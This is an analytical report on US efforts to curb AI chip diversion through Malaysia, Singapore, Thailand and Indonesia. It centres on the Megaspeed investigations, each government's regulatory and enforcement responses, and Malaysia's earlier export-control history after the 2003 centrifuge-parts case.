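Nvidia attributed 18% of its revenue in the year to January 2025, or about US$24 billion, to customers billed in Singapore. This made some American politicians suspicious. Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, told parliament in February 2025 that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. He explained that multinational companies often pay for purchases through a regional office and have the goods sent elsewhere.

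The explanation is convincing, though only partial. If customers had spent the whole US$24 billion on H100 servers at the prices Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary paid, they would have bought about 780,000 chips. Running them would take roughly a gigawatt, nearly as much as all of Johor's operating data centres, and Singapore has little spare capacity.

But it does not establish where the chips went. Central billing is normal for a bank or a cloud company, but it is also convenient for a smuggler, because the buyer pays from one country and the chips are delivered to another. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, acknowledged in November 2026 that his government did not have full information on where the chips ended up.

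### The June 2025 check of Megaspeed

Singapore and the United States investigated Megaspeed separately for months. The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). Singapore's police and customs began theirs in February 2025, without a request from any other country, over possible false declarations about server purchases. The Ministry of Home Affairs says it learned of the American interest only on 24 June 2025.

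That day, officials from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out a post-shipment verification at Megaspeed in Singapore. In such a check, American officials ask a buyer to show what happened to goods it has received. Alice Huang, who then ran the company, was present. Singapore's police interviewed her the same day and took her passport to stop her from leaving.

The two governments describe the check slightly differently. The US departments said they conducted it with local law enforcement, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The Singaporean ministry described a voluntary check by BIS and a police interview that was part of Singapore's own investigation. The accounts are compatible, but Singapore's makes clear that its police were not enforcing American export law.

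Calling the visit "voluntary" somewhat understates the pressure on Singapore and Megaspeed to allow it. BIS officials cannot force their way into an office in Singapore, but under a policy from October 2022, BIS can restrict a company's supplies if the company's government prevents a check for 60 days.

Neither government has published the results. A check in Singapore was also poorly suited to finding missing hardware, because Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, had placed most of the company's known server orders. The officials could examine invoices and question Alice Huang, but they would have had to visit the Malaysian data centres to count the machines.

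According to the American statement, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Yet in July Speedmatrix recorded a US$804 million order with the server maker Aivres for Nvidia's GB300 racks, and in December Nvidia was still defending Megaspeed in public. The list may have stopped only direct sales, or Aivres may never have delivered the racks. If Aivres did deliver them, the ban had almost no effect.

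In February 2026 Singapore concluded that it did not have enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. It did find that she had knowingly given police inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed, so it gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning. She got her passport back and left on 26 February. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began, which will make prosecutions difficult even if the evidence improves.

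### Singapore's complaint about American help

In the ministry's statement, Singapore's complaint that it received "limited information or assistance" from the United States concerned Supermicro, the American company that supplied some of the servers under investigation. Some reports suggested a broader complaint. *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026) describes it as a complaint about help with the Megaspeed investigation.

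The police wanted to compare what buyers had declared in Singapore with records in other countries. They say Supermicro gave limited cooperation. Singaporean officials asked the American authorities for help on 7 July 2025 and have repeated the request to the Department of Justice and the FBI several times since September 2025.

American prosecutors may have held back because they were presumably preparing their own case against Supermicro's co-founder, whom they charged in March 2026. That would not fully explain why Singapore was still waiting eight months later. When Garekar asked about the complaint, the Department of Justice pointed to its March press release and the FBI did not respond.

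Singapore also asked other countries where the servers might have gone. The servers had passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia, but Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said on 13 November that his government had received no formal request from Singapore. The two countries' police forces may have been in contact informally. Malaysian police had been investigating alleged diversion of Nvidia chips since April 2025, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026), although the home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, would not say whether they had found evidence. Unless the police were looking only at other companies, their inquiry makes the Malaysian trade minister's statement that Speedmatrix was not under investigation less reassuring.

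Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, discussed Megaspeed with the US deputy secretary of state, Christopher Landau, during a visit to Washington on 12 and 13 November. Both governments promised to keep talking but gave no details. On 24 November, hours after Washington moved to blacklist Megaspeed and two other Singaporean companies, Lawrence Wong said that Singapore was working on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement". *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong Pei Ting, 2026) reports that Lawrence Wong also repeated the complaint in broader terms, saying that not all the information Singapore had asked for "was forthcoming".

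The mechanism could mean more checks like the one in June 2025, with faster sharing of customs and company records. This would differ greatly from the trade agreement that Malaysia signed but never ratified, in which Malaysia promised to align its controls with American ones. Singapore would give American investigators access without adopting American law, and would have to decide case by case how much access to give.

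### Thailand's exposure

Washington's first known threat to Thailand was the draft rule of July 2025, which would have restricted AI chip shipments to Thailand and Malaysia. Neither government had commented on the draft when The Nation Thailand published *US plans to restrict AI chip exports to Thailand and Malaysia* (2025). Malaysia announced its permit rule nine days later. Thailand has had a trade control law since 2019, but it too is aimed at weapons of mass destruction, and it is much less clear whether Thailand has tightened its rules on AI chips.

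In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Congress that allies could buy AI chips if they used them in data centres approved by Washington and run by cloud operators it had certified, The Nation Thailand reported. The November 2026 rule contains a weaker version of this idea. Buyers with an American parent company do not need the new country licence, and The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) points out that this could give American cloud companies an advantage in Thailand.

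American prosecutors have described smuggling routes through Thailand in two cases, one in Florida and one announced in March 2026. Megaspeed (Thailand), one of the seven companies that Washington blacklisted in November, had planned a large project in Bangkok. The Straits Times reports that the company's internal records show an agreement to buy US$22 million of non-Nvidia components for 85 racks of GB200 servers, which were due to be installed at a Bangkok data centre in April 2025.

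If each rack held the usual 72 chips, the project would have had 6,120. Together they would have had about 20 times the computing power that a data centre can now provide to Chinese companies without a licence. The racks would have cost roughly US$270 million at the price Speedmatrix paid for the slightly newer GB300. Reuters could not establish which of the deals in the records went ahead, so the racks may never have reached Bangkok.

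Thailand has a 750-billion-baht (more than US$20 billion) pipeline of data centre projects. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Put Thailand's 750-Billion-Baht Data Centre Pipeline* (2026) describes the limits on serving Chinese companies as the main danger to it. The country's central bank, however, expected a limited impact, subject to conditions, according to Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026).

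Both assessments could be right. A central bank is concerned with the whole economy, which could cope well enough even if a developer that had borrowed to build for a Chinese tenant went bankrupt.

### Indonesia's data centre projects

Indonesia has less operating capacity than Johor alone, so the American rule threatens its plans more than its existing business. It has about 468 megawatts installed, more than 1,500 under construction and another 4,600 in the pipeline (Juwita, 2026, *Business players warn against confining data centers to industrial estates*). More than 60% of its data centres are in Greater Jakarta and Batam (Setiawan, 2026, *Deciphering Indonesia's data center dilemma*).

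The largest AI project with published details is in Batam, where the Australian company Firmus and DayOne, the operator of the big Nusajaya campus in Johor, plan a 360-megawatt campus with up to 170,000 Nvidia chips. *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026) also describes a much smaller project in Purwakarta, West Java. Raia Grid, a joint venture between the Arsari Group and the telecoms company Indosat, was due to start assembling 140 to 150 Nvidia chips there in December.

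Neither project has an American parent, so both would normally need American licences for their chips. Raia Grid's order would fit in about two GB300 racks, but the country licence has no minimum quantity. If Firmus and DayOne wanted to rent a substantial part of the Batam campus to Chinese companies, they would also need a remote access licence.

There is no reliable figure for Chinese companies' share of Indonesian capacity, but one project is on record. Megaspeed's papers connect Apex, the Alibaba subsidiary that was Megaspeed's main customer, to 625 systems in Indonesia under an arrangement worth about US$340 million. The papers also mention loans involving Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary.

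### Did Indonesian police search Megaspeed?

The subsidiary, PT Megaspeed International Indonesia, has an official address in the Cyber 1 building in South Jakarta. When Soeriaatmadja visited in November 2026, the subsidiary was not on the tenant list. A receptionist said it worked from the office of another company, MettaDC, and someone there said Megaspeed also rented space at an industrial estate in West Java.

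A senior Indonesian official, speaking anonymously, told Soeriaatmadja that police had searched Megaspeed's premises earlier in 2026 at the FBI's request. He said they found racks that appeared to be still packed, and no AI chips. He also alleged that most of the Nvidia hardware Megaspeed companies bought had probably gone to Indonesia, and that investigators believed much of it then went to China, possibly by private jet.

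The national police chief, Suyudi Ario Seto, denied the next day that any search had taken place. He confirmed that the FBI had asked for one and said detectives were still looking into the case, according to *Kapolri Suyudi Akui Ada Permintaan FBI, tapi Tepis Kabar Penggeledahan Kantor Megaspeed* (Yunizar, 2026). The minister coordinating security policy, Dudung Abdurachman, said the authorities could not yet prove the smuggling allegation.

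The police chief's denial deserves more weight because he spoke on the record about his own force. But the anonymous official described the visit in specific detail, which would be odd if it never happened. Officers might have inspected the premises with the tenant's permission, which the police would not count as a formal search. The FBI's request is the only part that both men confirm.

The private jet allegation is hard to believe for most of Megaspeed's hardware, though more plausible for a few valuable shipments. Speedmatrix's four known orders for H100 and H200 servers totalled 6,516 machines. Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms. At that weight, the full order would come to nearly 850 tonnes, and moving even half of it by private jet would probably take more than a hundred flights. Megaspeed had also leased a lot of data centre space in Malaysia, which it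 would hardly have needed if most of the servers were going to Indonesia.

Empty racks would be consistent with the smuggling allegation, but equally consistent with servers never having arrived. Investigators would need the shipping records to tell which happened. They could start with the Gigabyte unit that supplied Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary. Gigabyte is the Taiwanese manufacturer whose rack turned up in Shanghai.

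### Indonesia's reply to the November rule

Indonesia was reviewing the rule's effects by 19 November, according to CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* (2026). Eight days later the communication and digital affairs minister, Meutya Hafid, announced three measures, which Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026) lists:

- ministries would agree on a single national position
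- the government would keep enforcing its existing rules and strengthen oversight of digital infrastructure
- officials would talk to Washington about how the licences would work

As part of Indonesia's second measure, Hafid urged data centre operators to know who their customers are and what they use the computing power for. Under Malaysia's proposed data centre law, as its trade minister has described it, officials would count chips without asking operators about either. This information matters most for controlling rentals, but Hafid did not announce a deadline for collecting it, a penalty or a duty to report it to the government.

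Hafid also pointed out that the American rule doesn't cover most AI services the Indonesian public uses, such as product recommendations. This does little to help the Batam developers, because their chips need a country licence whatever their customers use them for.

The day before Hafid spoke, the technology site Engadget cited a Financial Times report that Nvidia had suspended AI server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro had told customers in the four countries that Nvidia was not allowing their orders to ship. The Indonesian ministry said the companies had not officially notified it, and Antara News reports that it was unclear whether the suspension was temporary.

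Such a suspension would go further than the rule, which still lets sellers apply for licences. It would also affect operators that no one has accused of anything. None of the three Indonesian measures could quickly restart the deliveries, because that decision would be Nvidia's.

### How the four countries compare

| | Malaysia | Singapore | Thailand | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main legal tool | Permit rule for AI chip exports since July 2025 | Fraud law | Trade control law of 2019 | Police inquiry and advice to operators |
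| Use of criminal law | Police inquiry since April 2025; customs seizures; no known charges | Four people and four companies charged | Known charges are American | Inquiry after an FBI request |
| Chinese demand | About half of capacity, by an industry estimate | Chinese companies buy and rent through Singaporean subsidiaries | Chinese tenants are the main risk to planned projects | One known Alibaba-linked project; share unknown |
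| American tariff before February 2026 | 19% | 10% | 19% | 19% |

Singapore has brought the most charges, although Malaysia has the most specific chip rule. A country does not seem to need a rule for AI chips to prosecute people who divert them, at least when those people lie to suppliers.

Singapore also has less to lose from tougher enforcement. Most of the chips its companies buy go to data centres elsewhere, so a prosecution in Singapore may leave a Malaysian landlord with an empty data hall. Singapore has its own reason to act against fraud, too, because its reputation as a place to invoice, borrow and set up subsidiaries is valuable to it.

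Thailand and Indonesia are harder to assess because little is public about their Chinese tenants. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand's Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the China-linked share of Southeast Asian capacity at about 32% to 63%. The industry's estimate for Malaysia falls near the middle, as expected given how much of the region's capacity is there. The range is too wide to draw much from it about Jakarta or Bangkok, and "China-linked" could include Chinese landlords with other tenants.

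Washington can use trade to put pressure on all four countries. The emergency tariffs are gone, but in the November rule Washington threatens to restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia had faced much higher tariffs than Singapore, so they have more reason to take that threat seriously.

### Did the pressure move business between countries?

Megaspeed's records suggest that it did not leave Malaysia for Thailand or Indonesia after Washington began pressing Malaysia in March 2025. Its Bangkok racks were due for installation in April 2025, so it had almost certainly planned that project before the pressure on Malaysia became public. Its largest known Malaysian deals came later. It agreed to lease 96 megawatts from YTL in May, ordered the 249 GB300 racks in July and recorded a proposed 100-megawatt deal in August, a month after Malaysia's permit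 rule took effect.

A neocloud with servers in Johor had nothing to gain from moving them to Bangkok, because the permit rule did not restrict renting and the move would have required new space and a new power connection.

The Batam campus is also weak evidence of a shift. DayOne already operates in Johor, and Firmus agreed in September 2026 to provide OpenAI with capacity at two Malaysian sites. Both companies appear to be expanding into Indonesia while keeping their Malaysian business. The property firm Savills reported growing interest in Thailand in July 2026, but this is weak evidence too, because Savills linked the interest to Malaysia's stricter vetting of projects rather than to chips.

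Smugglers can switch countries more easily than data centre operators because they do not need a building or a power connection. The defendants in the Florida case allegedly used both Malaysia and Thailand, and other cases describe routes through Singapore and Taiwan, so smugglers had alternatives. But several of these routes were in use at the same time, and some before Malaysia introduced its permit rule, so the cases do not show that enforcement in one country drove smugglers to another.

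Since November 2026, moving among the four countries has made even less sense, because the same country licence applies in all of them and Nvidia has reportedly stopped shipping there. A neocloud with customers outside China could avoid the country licence by building elsewhere, such as in Japan, but a neocloud that wants to rent large clusters to Chinese companies would need a remote access licence there too. The Batam campus will be an early test of whether developers wait for American licences or take their chips elsewhere.

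## How quickly governments responded, and why

Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia usually responded publicly to Washington within days, but Malaysia's permit rule of July 2025 is the only new rule on AI chips that any government in the region is known to have adopted under this pressure.

### Timing the responses

The clock starts with a trigger, which here means a request, threat or measure from Washington with a known date. It then runs separately for three kinds of response:

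- A **statement** is anything officials say, promise or advise without legal force.
- A **binding rule** creates a legal duty.
- An **enforcement act** is a seizure, a criminal charge or another compulsory step against a person or company. Opening an inquiry does not count, because a government can do that and then do nothing more.

| Country | Trigger | Response | Kind | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
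| Malaysia | Request to monitor Nvidia shipments, public on 24 March 2025 | Minister promises tighter rules | Statement | Same day |
| Malaysia | Same request | Permit rule | Binding rule | 112 days |
| Malaysia | Same request | First known airport seizure | Enforcement act | 438 days |
| Malaysia | Same request | AI chips added to the Strategic Items List | Binding rule | Still unlisted after 480 days |
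| Malaysia | Reported draft licence rule, 4 July 2025 | Permit rule | Binding rule | 10 days |
| Malaysia | Licence rule, public by 17 November 2026 | Minister says operators should comply | Statement | 1 day |
| Malaysia | Blacklist, 23 November 2026 | Advice to refuse seven companies | Statement | About 1 day |
| Singapore | American check of Megaspeed, 24 June 2025 | Police take Alice Huang's passport | Enforcement act | Same day |
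| Singapore | Licence rule | Agreement to keep discussing access to American technology | Statement | 1 day |
| Thailand | Reported draft licence rule | New rule on AI chips | Binding rule | None known after 17 months |
| Indonesia | Licence rule | Three planned measures | Statement | 10 days |

The fastest response may have taken hours. CNA had reported Malaysia's advice on the blacklist by 1.52 p.m. on 24 November, when it was not yet 1 a.m. in Washington.

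Two of the enforcement figures depend heavily on definitions. Malaysian police opened an inquiry into alleged chip diversion in April 2025. If that inquiry counted as enforcement, Malaysia's interval would fall from 438 days to between 8 and 37. Singapore's same-day response looks faster than it was, because its police had been investigating Megaspeed since February.

### What the intervals cannot show

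The table can include only pressure that became public. The March 2025 date is when Fortune and others reported the trade minister's interview, not when American officials first made their request. His statement counts as a "same day" response only because it is how the public learned of the request. Malaysia therefore had at least 112 days to write its rule, and perhaps many more. The known accounts of the June 2025 check in Singapore appeared in November 2026.

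The response time also depends heavily on which event is counted as the trigger. The permit rule came 10 days after the report of the draft American rule, 112 days after the request became public, and more than five months after Reuters named Malaysia as a suspected smuggling route. Washington acted on chips or trade in most months of 2025, so a permit rule on almost any date would have closely followed some American threat. The 112-day figure is the most useful of the three because the request was addressed to Malaysia and asked for action on chips. The report of the draft American rule may explain when MITI, the trade ministry, announced the permit rule, but officials had probably started work on it earlier.

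The four countries have only one binding rule between them, so an average response time can't be calculated. Thailand's apparent lack of response may be partly due to limited coverage in English. It is too early to say much about the November 2026 licence rule, since only 18 days had passed by 5 December.

### Did Malaysia act to protect its supply of chips?

Roughly speaking, Malaysia tightened its rules in 2025 and early 2026 when Washington threatened its supply of American chips, and slowed down when the threat receded. This is what we would expect if it mainly feared losing access to those chips. It also had a lot to protect, with nearly US$100 billion invested in its data centres since 2021, according to AsiaOne.

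Export Compliance Daily's *Former BIS Official New Malaysian Controls Could Convince US to Loosen AI* (2025) quotes Collmann Griffin, a former adviser at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), suggesting that the permit rule could be "part of a deal" in which Washington dropped some restrictions on Malaysia in return for Malaysian controls. Griffin stressed that he was speculating, and no such deal has come to light. If there was one, it gave Malaysia 16 months without a country licence requirement.

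Thailand is a problem for this explanation. The July 2025 draft also threatened Thailand's chip supply, but Thailand is not known to have adopted a rule in response. One could reply that Thailand had fewer data centres to protect at the time. That is reasonable, but it makes the explanation harder to disprove.

Malaysia's response in November 2026 is also weaker than the explanation suggests. Washington had by then imposed the licence requirement it drafted in 2025, and Malaysia responded with advice and a proposed law. Perhaps the government saw less point in a new rule once it could no longer prevent the American one. But BIS is taking comments on its rule until 19 January 2027 and could still revise it. If fear for the chip supply drives Malaysian policy, Malaysia has good reason to offer Washington something concrete around then.

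### Did Malaysia offer the permit rule in the tariff talks?

If the tariff explanation is right, Malaysia should have made concessions shortly before tariff deadlines and lost interest once the tariffs went away. The permit rule came during the talks, 18 days before the deadline of 1 August 2025. Badrul Hisham (2025), in *Strengthening Strategic Trade Governance in the Semiconductor Age*, writes that without an agreement Malaysia risked tariffs of 24% or more on nearly 12% of its export lines. Malaysia's promise in October 2025 to align with American export controls was clearly part of the trade bargain, and the government did not ratify it after the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs.

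The permit rule is less clearly part of the same bargain. Thailand and Indonesia got the same 19% tariff as Malaysia without any known rule on AI chips, so Washington did not require one for that rate. American officials had also asked for chip monitoring before President Donald Trump announced his tariffs in April 2025.

Tariff pressure also does little to explain Malaysia's actions in 2026. Malaysian customs made its first known seizures after the emergency tariffs had ended. Washington then tied Malaysia's new, lower tariff to reforms on forced labour, as Yusof reported. Tariffs may have added to the urgency in July 2025, but they do not explain Malaysia's chip policy on their own.

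### Did investors and lenders force the government's hand?

If investors and lenders were the main influence, the government would have acted after they did. The events of one week in November 2026 fit this very well. On 10 November the trade minister said Speedmatrix was not under investigation. By 13 November YTL Power's shares had fallen sharply and, as Teoh reported, banks had paused many data centre loans.

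That day MITI said it had "never cleared" Megaspeed or Speedmatrix and announced customs checks, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). The American licence rule was not yet public, so it could not have directly caused this change of tone. But ministers and bankers had read the same news about Megaspeed and may both have expected Washington to act.

The explanation does not fit July 2025. No lenders are known to have pulled back before the permit rule, and investment was growing quickly. Lenders also do not necessarily want strict rules. A Malaysian crackdown would hurt a bank that has financed a building for Chinese tenants, just as an American one would.

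### Was Malaysia protecting its reputation?

A host government also has its own reasons to stop smuggling. Badrul Hisham argues that trust has become "a form of economic capital" in the semiconductor industry, because companies prefer countries with reliable controls and little diversion. MITI made a similar point when it announced the permit rule, promising that it would "not tolerate the misuse of its jurisdiction", according to Newswav's *Govt enforces export controls on US-origin AI chips under strategic trade law*.

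A government with this motive should act without being asked and keep enforcing its rules when foreign pressure eases. The airport seizures of June and October 2026 fit this prediction better than they fit the other explanations, because Washington was making few public demands of Malaysia at the time.

Malaysia's review of its Strategic Trade Act adds only weak further support. MITI was already reviewing the Act in October 2023, 17 months before the American request became public. But according to The Star's *Miti reviewing Strategic Trade Act 2010* (2023), the review aimed to streamline the rules and deal with controls that might hinder growth, so it could have loosened controls as easily as tightened them.

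Malaysia is not known to have published its permit figures, prosecuted smugglers or kept a register of chips, though a government that wanted to be known for ports free of smuggling would also have good reason to do these things. Singapore is a better example of a government with this motive. It brought fraud charges in February 2025 after an anonymous tip-off and started investigating Megaspeed without a request from another country.

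The threat to the chip supply seems the best explanation for the timing of the permit rule. This conclusion is tentative because the report of the draft American rule and the announcement of the 25% tariff came only three days apart. Banks and investors probably had more to do with the government's change of tone in November 2026, and Malaysia's own interest in stopping smugglers may partly explain the airport seizures.

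### The centrifuge parts of 2003

Malaysia had faced similar American pressure two decades earlier, and took about six years to pass a law. On 4 October 2003 inspectors searched the ship *BBC China* in the Italian port of Taranto and confiscated five containers bound for Libya. The containers held parts for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. The parts were packed in wooden boxes with the logo of SCOPE, a Malaysian engineering company.

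The Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) describes how the order came about. SCOPE ran a factory near Kuala Lumpur with about 30 permanent staff. B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman based in Dubai, placed a one-off order worth about RM13 million and said the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Tahir worked with A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist whose network sold nuclear technology to Libya and other countries. SCOPE sent four shipments to Dubai, and the police found no document showing that it had exported anything directly to Libya.

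The police concluded that Tahir and a Swiss consultant had misled SCOPE, and that nobody at the company had broken Malaysian law, because none controlled such parts. MITI gave a similar answer about the Singapore server case in March 2025. Both findings were probably correct, and they showed why Washington wanted Malaysia to change its law.

### Quick promises and a slow law

Malaysia cooperated quickly in 2003, at least in private. American and British intelligence officers approached the Malaysian police on 10 November, and three days later the prime minister ordered an investigation. In January 2004 Najib Razak, then deputy prime minister, told a visiting American official that Malaysia would help monitor restricted exports, according to The Star's *Malaysia to monitor restricted export items* (2004).

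The government was much less willing to write new rules. In March 2004 John Wolf, a US assistant secretary of state, visited Kuala Lumpur and urged Malaysia to bring its export controls up to international standards, VOA reported. The foreign minister, Syed Hamid Albar, replied that he did not "see any necessity", according to *A WMD Discovery in Malaysia and Counter-Terrorism Concerns* (Simon, 2004).

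Malaysia had little reason to fear the consequences of refusing. Washington had already softened its tone, saying it did not mean to implicate the Malaysian government. Abdullah Ahmad Badawi, the prime minister, said he did not expect the United States to impose sanctions over "this one small incident", according to Dawn's *Malaysia faces US sanctions* (2004). The case was also awkward for Abdullah because his son part-owned SCOPE's parent company. Simon notes that the son acquired his majority share after SCOPE completed the order and that nothing indicated he knew about it.

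In April 2004 the United Nations Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every member state to control exports that could help spread weapons of mass destruction. According to MITI's *Strategic Trade Act 2010*, the Malaysian Cabinet decided on 5 October 2005, about 19 months after Wolf's visit, to write a comprehensive law. The lower house of parliament passed it on 5 April 2010, four and a half years after the Cabinet's decision.

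Lieggi, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, attributes much of the delay to economics. Malaysia saw export controls as a threat to trade and growth, and governments across Southeast Asia regarded Resolution 1540 as an "unfunded mandate". Lieggi also says that smugglers supplying Iran and Pakistan moved to Malaysian ports after Dubai tightened its controls under American pressure. From August 2008, American prosecutors brought at least six cases over military technology that had passed through Malaysia.

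Najib became prime minister in 2009 and wanted warmer relations with Washington. American experts helped draft the export control law, and President Barack Obama's nuclear security summit, on 12 and 13 April 2010, gave Najib a deadline. *Malaysia Finally Adopts National Export Controls* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) suggests that he did not want to arrive in Washington "empty-handed". The Cabinet approved the bill on 26 March, and the lower house passed it on 5 April.

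The deadline sped up the first vote more than the rest of the process. The upper house did not vote until 6 May, after the summit. MITI aimed to bring the Act into force in October 2010, but its *Regulatory Updates* (2025) gives the actual date as 1 January 2011, almost seven years after Wolf's visit.

### Why the permit rule took months

The permit rule was so much faster mainly because Malaysia already had the Strategic Trade Act. In 2004 the government had to agree on a policy, draft a law, get it through parliament and set up a permit system. In 2025 an official could issue a directive under section 12, and MITI already had the forms and the staff.

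Washington also had more leverage in 2025. It could threaten to restrict Malaysia's supply of chips and raise tariffs on its exports at the same time. In 2004, the prime minister did not take the risk of sanctions seriously. But even a much more frightened government could hardly have passed a new export control law in 112 days.

The new rule was limited by its reliance on the older Act, which is aimed at weapons of mass destruction. In 2010 Lieggi predicted that many in Malaysia would be reluctant to block shipments without clear proof of a weapons purpose, which she called "a very difficult standard to meet". That standard is even harder to meet for AI chips, because most Chinese buyers want them for commercial work.

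A control designed for AI chips would probably require amending the Act, and Malaysia still changes its laws slowly. MITI's second review of the Act ran from 2023 to 2025. In November 2025, MITI officials told an industry seminar in Singapore that the amendments would take effect in 2026, on a date still to be decided. By December 2026, more than three years after the review began, the amendments were not known to be in force.

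In both 2004 and 2025, Malaysian officials made promises within weeks, but changing the law took years. In between, Malaysia passed a law that let it act without going back to parliament, so the difference between the two responses is a poor measure of how much more responsive the government has become.

Other governments in the region may not have this option. Panellists at a conference described in Pacific Forum (2024) discussed how unevenly Southeast Asian countries had implemented such controls. A government without a working permit system would need much longer than Malaysia to produce a similar rule, however worried it was about its chips.

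### Recognising only United Nations sanctions

Malaysia's stated policy is to recognise only sanctions imposed by the United Nations Security Council. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said so in November 2023 in response to an American bill to punish foreign supporters of Hamas, according to The Star's *PM* (2023). In May 2024 the home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, repeated the policy to the US Treasury's top sanctions official, who was in Kuala Lumpur to discuss money moving to Iran, according to Free Malaysia Today's *We don’t recognise sanctions by individual nations, says home minister* (2024). The police took a similar position in 2004, before Anwar's government, when they said that Malaysia supported investigations through the International Atomic Energy Agency and rejected a "unilateral approach".

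Sanctions usually restrict dealings with particular countries, companies or people, while export controls restrict particular goods. Malaysia could therefore regulate AI chips without breaking its policy on sanctions. But the policy helps explain why Malaysia cited UN Security Council Resolution 1540 when it notified the WTO of its chip controls. Citing the resolution let the government present a measure that Washington wanted as part of Malaysia's duties to the United Nations.

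The Entity List is harder to reconcile with the policy because it names particular companies. Malaysia's promise in the 2025 trade agreement to cooperate on the list was controversial enough that MITI's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) opens with the question of whether the agreement would force Malaysia to follow American sanctions. MITI's response to the November 2026 blacklist was only advice, so Malaysia could still say it had not recognised the list in law. But the advice may affect Speedmatrix, which needs somewhere to keep its servers, about as much as legal recognition would.

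Anwar limited this cooperation on 1 December 2026, when he said that Malaysia accepted the American chip rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Two weeks earlier, his trade minister had told data centre operators to comply with the rule, without making that distinction.

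Anwar's distinction does not match how the rule works. Companies with an American parent are exempt from the new country licence, but other buyers need one. Malaysia cannot waive that requirement, and Nvidia will follow American law whatever Anwar says, but the government can refuse to write similar restrictions into Malaysian law. If Anwar keeps to this position, Malaysia is more likely to tighten its checks on smuggling than to stop Chinese companies from renting chips.
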